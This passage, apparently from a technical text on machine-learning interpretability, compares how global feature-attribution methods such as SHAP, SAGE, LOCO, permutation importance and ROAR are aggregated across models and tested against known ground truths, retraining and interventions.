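A scientist studying tumors has no reason to care which random seed produced the model, so it is a mistake to claim from one model that perimeter matters more than area, even if the SHAP values are exact. Averaging over models helps, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, because 25 models can all make the same kind of error.

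### Averaging the models first

An alternative is to average the models' predictions and explain the resulting ensemble, which can give a different result from averaging the explanations. Suppose the target depends only on x₁, and training is equally likely to produce either the earlier model, x₁ + x₂, or x₁ − x₂. Both features have the same mean absolute SHAP value in each model, so averaging these values makes x₂ look as important as x₁. Averaging the predictions gives x₁, so x₂ correctly scores 0.

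SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging each row's signed values across models before taking absolute values gives the same result as explaining the ensemble. DASH takes absolute values first, so errors that differ in sign between models add up instead of canceling. Both approaches give A and C equal scores for the models "A" and "C".

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares averaging importance scores across models with averaging the models' predictions, for both LOCO and SAGE. Its main result concerns excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The error in a LOCO score is the difference from Zhao and Williamson's formula (excess risk without feature j minus excess risk with all features) plus noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rows. Averaging LOCO scores over many models reduces the noise but leaves the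 average difference in excess risk unchanged. Averaging predictions reduces the excess risks, because for a convex loss such as squared error, an ensemble's expected loss is never higher than its members' average expected loss. SAGE has a similar formula that covers all subsets of features.

For LOCO with squared error, the paper also derives that averaging the predictions of B models whose outputs have a correlation of ρ multiplies the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by 45 percent.

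This formula is generally too optimistic. Its derivation drops the part of the excess risk that comes from errors all the models share, which averaging can't remove. Dropping it is valid only if the shared errors are equally large with and without feature j. Lower excess risks also don't guarantee a better LOCO score. If the excess risk is 0.3 both with and without the feature, the two cancel and the score is exact. If averaging then reduces them to 0.2 without the feature and 0.1 with it, the score is off by 0.1.

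In experiments, however, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the scores. On three standard test functions with 20 features and 512 rows, LOCO scores from an ensemble of neural networks were closer to the true values than averaged LOCO scores, and they separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. Averaging the scores sometimes reduced their variance more, but left a larger bias. The choice made almost no difference for conditional permutation importance, which compares the same model's loss before and after a feature is permuted, so the excess risks cancel.

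A larger test used blood proteins to predict body mass index for 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. The ensemble of ten boosted-tree models had an R² of 0.62, and its members averaged 0.54. Its LOCO scores gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins known to be linked to insulin and body fat, while the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the true importances are unknown. On breast cancer gene data, the ensemble recovered more of the established driver genes.

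For a scientist using LOCO or SAGE, explaining the ensemble is therefore the better default. The paper's analysis doesn't cover mean absolute SHAP, but the example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ suggests the same choice there. For an auditor, the ensemble is the right model to explain only if it also makes the decisions. A bank that deploys the ensemble gets a ranking that is faithful to its model and likely to change less after retraining, but the bank has to run every member for each prediction.

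## How global attributions are tested

A stable ranking can still be wrong, and correctness is harder to check than stability because nobody can look up the true importance of a feature in a neural network. Researchers have tested attributions by comparing them with the right answer in cases where it is known, removing features and retraining the model, intervening inside a model, and checking whether different methods agree.

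### Data from known equations

When the data come from a known formula, the experimenter knows which features matter and how. Aldeia and de França (*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, 2024) used the Feynman benchmark, a set of 100 physics equations. For each equation, they trained ten kinds of model on 1,000 noise-free rows. The models ranged from linear regression to neural networks and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They ran each global method, including permutation importance, mean absolute SHAP and SAGE, on both the trained model and the equation, and compared the two lists of scores.

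One of their measures is the cosine similarity,

cos(e, φ) = Σ eⱼφⱼ / (√Σ eⱼ² × √Σ φⱼ²),

where e is the list from the equation and φ the list from the trained model. A value of 1 means that the scores are in the same proportions. The median was at least 0.98 for every method and every kind of model, which sounds impressive until one looks at the control. Importances assigned at random scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

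Cosine similarity is a lenient measure because global scores are rarely negative, and two short lists of positive numbers tend to score as similar. In the switch example, mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they rank B and G in opposite orders. Aldeia and de França also take the high values as evidence that the methods find the correct sign of each effect, but mean absolute SHAP discards the sign.

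A more basic problem with the reference list is that each method's scores for the trained model are compared only with the same method's scores for the equation. A method that returned the same list for every model would get a perfect 1, so the benchmark mostly measures how well the trained model reproduces the equation. Consistent with this, symbolic regression gave the most accurate models and the smallest errors in the scores, while linear models did worst on both.

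A harder function from the same paper shows that knowing how the data were generated is not the same as knowing what a model learned. The target is 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), and the other four features have no effect on it. None of the models learned this function. One symbolic regression run produced a sum of nine cosines that used all five features, and at some points its gradient was zero for x and large for one or two irrelevant features. An attribution based on that gradient correctly describes the model, which does use those features, even though it is badly wrong when judged against the true formula.

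High accuracy doesn't remove the ambiguity. C is an exact copy of A, so the earlier model that outputs C is perfectly accurate, but a benchmark built on the formula "A" would penalise a method for correctly attributing that model's output to C.

In the benchmark, the median time to compute global scores for random forests was 7 seconds for permutation importance, 111 for SHAP and 3,117 for SAGE.

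### Networks converted into trees

Knowing the right attribution for a model requires knowing what the model computes. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) work this out from the network's weights, using a method called RENTT. It applies to networks whose neurons are piecewise linear. The most common kind, the ReLU, is on when its weighted sum is positive and outputs that sum. Otherwise it outputs 0. For a given set of neurons that are on, the network is a linear formula. RENTT builds a decision tree whose tests determine which neurons are on and whose leaves contain the corresponding formulas. The tree gives the same outputs as the network on the data, up to rounding.

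Each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of many features, so people can't read the tree directly. Monke and colleagues compute importances from the leaves instead. In a leaf with weights w, feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the output. To get a global score, they average the absolute contributions within each leaf, then average over the leaves. They call the result the ground truth and use it to evaluate three local methods (LIME, SHAP and the related BreakDown) and two global methods (SAGE and Shapley effects). They did not test permutation importance.

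The tree is exact, but weight times value is only one definition of importance. A small ReLU network that computes the switch example shows how odd this definition can be:

f = relu(A + 2 − 4G) + relu(B − 2 + 4G) − 2.

When G = 0, only the first neuron is on, and the formula becomes A − 4G. When G = 1, only the second is on, and the formula becomes B + 4G − 4, where the constant −4 cancels G's contribution of 4. A is always +1 or −1, so its absolute contribution is 1 throughout the first leaf and 0 in the second. Because the global score weights the two leaves equally, A and B both score 0.5, although three quarters of the rows fall in the first leaf. G scores 2, the average of 0 and 4.

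Changing every 2 in the network to 3 and every 4 to 6 leaves the outputs for all eight possible rows the same but raises G's score from 2 to 3. Larger numbers raise it without limit. Like Integrated Gradients, the score depends on what the network does at values of G between 0 and 1, which never occur.

Many of the errors that Monke and colleagues report come from differences in definition. For a network that had learned the function |x|, SHAP values differed from RENTT values by a constant 0.5, which is the average output that SHAP subtracts and RENTT doesn't. Another test used the function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃. Shapley effects measure variance, which grows with the square of the weight, so the correct ratio between x₁ and x₂ is 16 to 1 if the features are independent and equally spread out. The reported scores were 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of about 17 to 1, yet Monke and colleagues conclude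 that the method underestimates both features and exaggerates the gap between them.

Comparing rankings removes the difference in units, but the methods still define importance differently. On five of eight datasets, SAGE and Shapley effects ranked the features much as RENTT did. On a dataset about cars, their rankings agreed with RENTT's no more than chance would predict, and on a large forestry dataset they tended towards the opposite order. The comparison can't show which ranking described the network better. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can favour whichever meaning of importance the tester prefers.

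Comparing the network with its tree also tests the explainers without relying on the RENTT scores. The two models should have the same outputs, so a method that uses only outputs should give both the same attributions, apart from sampling noise. SAGE's attributions for the two models differed by 4 to 10 percent on most datasets but by 141 percent on the forestry data. Those from local methods often differed by more than 200 percent on classification tasks.

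Monke and colleagues blame the explainers, but the trees may be part of the cause. To save memory, RENTT leaves out every branch that no row in the data reaches. SHAP and SAGE with marginal removal run the model on invented rows, some of which would probably reach the missing branches. If the tree's outputs differ from the network's there, the attributions should differ too.

The conversion is also limited to small networks. Most networks in the experiments had 12 hidden neurons, and Monke and colleagues estimate that one with 10,000 would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. For small networks, a better use of the tree would be to calculate exact SHAP or SAGE values from its formulas and check the usual sampling estimates against them.

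### Removing features and retraining

When the question is which features help to predict the target, retraining provides a natural test. Covert and colleagues generated several thousand sets of features for each of five datasets and trained a new model on each set. They then added up the importance scores of the features in each set and measured how well this total tracked the new model's performance. The correlations were:

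| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Each feature alone | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| LOCO | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

The gap between SAGE and permutation importance is never more than 0.003, and on the credit data permutation importance is slightly ahead. On the breast cancer data, both did worse than scoring each gene by how well it predicts on its own. These results give little reason to use SAGE, given its extra computation, but they do give a reason to avoid LOCO when many features overlap. Removing one pixel from MNIST makes almost no difference to a retrained network, so the LOCO scores are mostly noise from training.

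High correlations are also easier to achieve than they look, because larger sets of features usually predict better and have larger totals. The switch example has only eight possible sets, so the correlation can be calculated exactly. It is 0.98 for both SAGE and mean absolute SHAP, and 0.96 for permutation importance. It is still 0.81 if every feature gets the same score, which gives no information about their relative importance. The effect of set size may also explain LOCO's negative result on MNIST. If most of its scores were slightly below zero by chance, the total would fall as the set grew. Comparing only sets of the same size would fix the problem, since equal scores would then give equal totals.

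The test favours SAGE because it rewards additive approximation of the loss, which SAGE scores optimise. It also gives any other method based on the loss an advantage over one based on outputs. Covert and colleagues did not include mean absolute SHAP in the comparison, and a low result would not have shown that it describes the model's outputs badly.

In a second test on MNIST, networks were trained on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was best at finding pixels that gave high accuracy. Scoring each pixel alone was best at finding pixels that gave low accuracy, though SAGE also did well. This test is closer to how a developer would use a ranking, and it shows differences between the methods that the correlations don't show.

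### ROAR

Image researchers use a similar test for local attributions. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The procedure is:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. In each image, blank out the pixels that its map ranks highest.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
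4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels removed.

Accuracy should fall faster when the map is better. Without retraining, a classifier that has never seen blanked-out pixels might fail just because the images look strange. Van der Linden and colleagues didn't retrain in their deletion tests on text, so those tests have this weakness.

Three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp) did no better than choosing pixels at random, and sometimes did worse. SmoothGrad took far more computation and brought no improvement. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

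These two successes are not independent, because for every pixel

average of the squares = (average)² + variance.

The first term on the right is the square of the plain SmoothGrad value, and the second is VarGrad. Since SmoothGrad alone did badly, the useful information seems to be mainly in the variance. If a pixel's gradient swings between large positive and large negative values, its SmoothGrad value is near zero because the signs cancel, as they do in signed averages of SHAP values. Both variants give that pixel a high score. People may not notice the difference, though, since VarGrad and SmoothGrad maps got similar numbers of votes in the NormLIME survey.

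*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which uses ROAR, points out a weakness in the test. The retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map traces the outline of a handwritten 8, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of an 8, which the model can learn to recognize.

The switch example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we remove the feature with the largest SHAP value from each row and retrain. The new model can still give the correct output in every row with G = 1. Where A and B differ in these rows, the removed feature is G. No other rows are missing G, so the model can use the gap as a sign that G was 1 and output B. Where A and B agree, the removed feature is B. Only these rows are missing B, so the model can use that gap as a sign that B equals A and output A.

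This problem does not arise for a global ranking, because the test removes the same columns from every row and the gaps carry no information. Duplicate features remain a problem in both cases. If a copy of A stays in the data, removing A and retraining does not reduce the model's performance, so a correct attribution to A fails the test. Like LOCO, the test therefore suits a scientist choosing measurements better than an auditor of a fixed model.

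### Interventions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP values with the effects of intervening on the 32,768 sparse-autoencoder signals inside GPT-2, instead of retraining. The average over sentences ranked active signals by the size of their effect but lost the direction.

The loss of direction has a simple explanation that the paper doesn't give. Its global score is the average of the signed SHAP values, not mean absolute SHAP. For a linear classifier this average is

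Φⱼ = wⱼ × (x̄ⱼ − μⱼ),

where wⱼ is the classifier's weight for signal j, x̄ⱼ the signal's average over the 2,000 sentences explained, and μⱼ its average over the 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of film reviews, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise. Its sign depends on which 100 sentences happened to be in the background. Its typical size, however, is larger for signals that vary more. The size of Φⱼ can therefore still be a rough guide to importance, although its sign means almost nothing.

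Another experiment in the paper supports this. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 116 signals that were active reasonably often, increased them one at a time instead of switching them off, and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The size of a signal's average SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect. For direction, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's raw weights, which need no SHAP calculation, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. Multiplying each weight by a number with a nearly random sign would remove this information about direction.

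The low correlations are weak evidence against SHAP itself. The SHAP values are exact for the linear classifier, but they explain the classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words. A signal can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". Testing the attributions as explanations of the classifier would require changing the signals and recording the classifier's output.

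Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they would know where the change in sentiment came from. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They tested whether SHAP would give high scores to the signals whose activity changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, local SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

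One suggested explanation is that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many signals. A simpler cause may also contribute. If SHAP explains the edited sentence, a signal that the deletion switched off looks the same as one that was never on, so its SHAP value doesn't reflect the change. Either way, an attribution is a poor tool for finding what is missing from an input. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task, so they can't show how well SHAP would work on signals in a larger model.

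### Changing features one at a time

Interventions on a table are much easier, because one can change a cell and run the model again. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, did this for classifiers that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. They gave each feature two scores:

- Its necessity is the share of cases in which changing the feature, and nothing else, changes the predicted class.
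- Its sufficiency is the share of cases in which copying the feature's value from a row of one class into a row of the other class switches the prediction to the first class.

They reasoned that a feature that LIME or SHAP ranks highly should also score highly on these measures. In some cases it didn't.

For the switch example, necessity is 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for G. Sufficiency is 0.656, 0.156 and 0.188, which happen to be the same as the SAGE scores. Both measures rank G above B, so permutation importance and SAGE would pass this test and mean absolute SHAP would fail it. It would fail even though the SHAP values are exact, because the average size of a SHAP value is a different quantity from the chance of flipping a prediction.

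The scores also treat features as independent, so, like other methods that do this, they can rely on impossible combinations of feature values. Someone who wants to know which single change would flip a prediction can sensibly measure necessity directly, without an attribution method, if they can check that the changed rows are realistic.

### Agreement between methods

When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers often check whether a new method agrees with an established one. Ferrere and colleagues compared the single-feature terms of their functional ANOVA with SHAP values on five public datasets. They ranked the features once by the average size of their ANOVA terms and once by the average size of their SHAP values, then calculated the rank correlation. The average across datasets was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the version of SHAP, and the lowest single value was 0.76,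 for boosted trees on bike rentals.

The day of the week accounts for that lowest value. It ranks third by SHAP, with 9.9 percent of the total, but seventh of eight by the single-feature terms, with 1.5 percent. The other features are in the same order in both lists. The likely cause is the interaction between the day and the hour, which SHAP values include and the single-feature terms leave out. Both rankings can therefore be right, and their disagreement is more informative about the model than the high correlations are.

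Ferrere and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish accuracy against a true explanation. Methods can agree because they share a definition or a flaw. In the four-point example, mean absolute SHAP, permutation importance and SAGE with marginal removal agree perfectly on the wrong feature because they share the flaw of running the model on impossible rows.

Attribution methods also often share definitions. In the GPT-2 study, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed completely for the linear classifier because they are the same formula with the baseline used there. For the neural classifier, these two and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but their correlations with the effects of interventions were below 0.3. In the RENTT experiments, SAGE and Shapley effects ranked features almost identically on all eight datasets, including the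 one where both tended towards the reverse of the RENTT order. This agreement is expected because, under squared error, the two scores differ only in scale when a model predicts its targets perfectly.

Checking for agreement is more useful for finding software errors. Two programs that compute the same quantity with the same background data should give the same scores, so a difference suggests a bug or too few samples. When the programs compute different quantities, it is sensible to calculate both by hand for a small model and check whether the software reproduces the expected difference.

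### Matching the test to the question

A test is informative only if it measures the quantity the score is supposed to describe. User studies, such as those of GAM and of the four SHAP summaries, show what people do with a score, but participants can like or understand an attribution that is wrong. For each method, the table gives the test that comes closest to measuring the intended quantity.

| Method | Question answered | True targets needed? | Retraining needed? | Best available test |
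|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | How far does the feature typically move the output from its average? | No | No | Exact values for a model with a known formula, using the same kind of removal |
| GAM | Which patterns of importance are common, and how common? | No | No | A model with known groups of rows, and a comparison of each medoid with its cluster's average |
| Shapley effects | What share of the output's variance belongs to the feature? | No | No | Functions whose variances can be calculated by hand |
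| Permutation importance | How much worse does this model predict when the feature is scrambled? | Yes | No | Repeated shuffles on new held-out rows |
| Conditional permutation importance | How much does this model lose when plausible values replace the real ones? | Yes | No, but it needs a model of the feature given the others | Simulated data with known irrelevant features, to count false alarms |
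| LOCO | How much worse is the best model one can train without the feature? | Yes | Yes | Simulated data with a known best predictor, and repeated training runs |
| R-LOCO | In which groups of rows does the feature improve predictions? | Yes, or the model's own outputs | Yes | A model with known regions, compared with grouped SHAP values |
| SAGE | How much of the model's accuracy belongs to the feature? | Yes | No | The same model's loss after removing sets of features of equal size |
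| Surrogate model | Which simple rule best imitates the model? | No | Only the surrogate | Fidelity on held-out rows, measured separately within groups |
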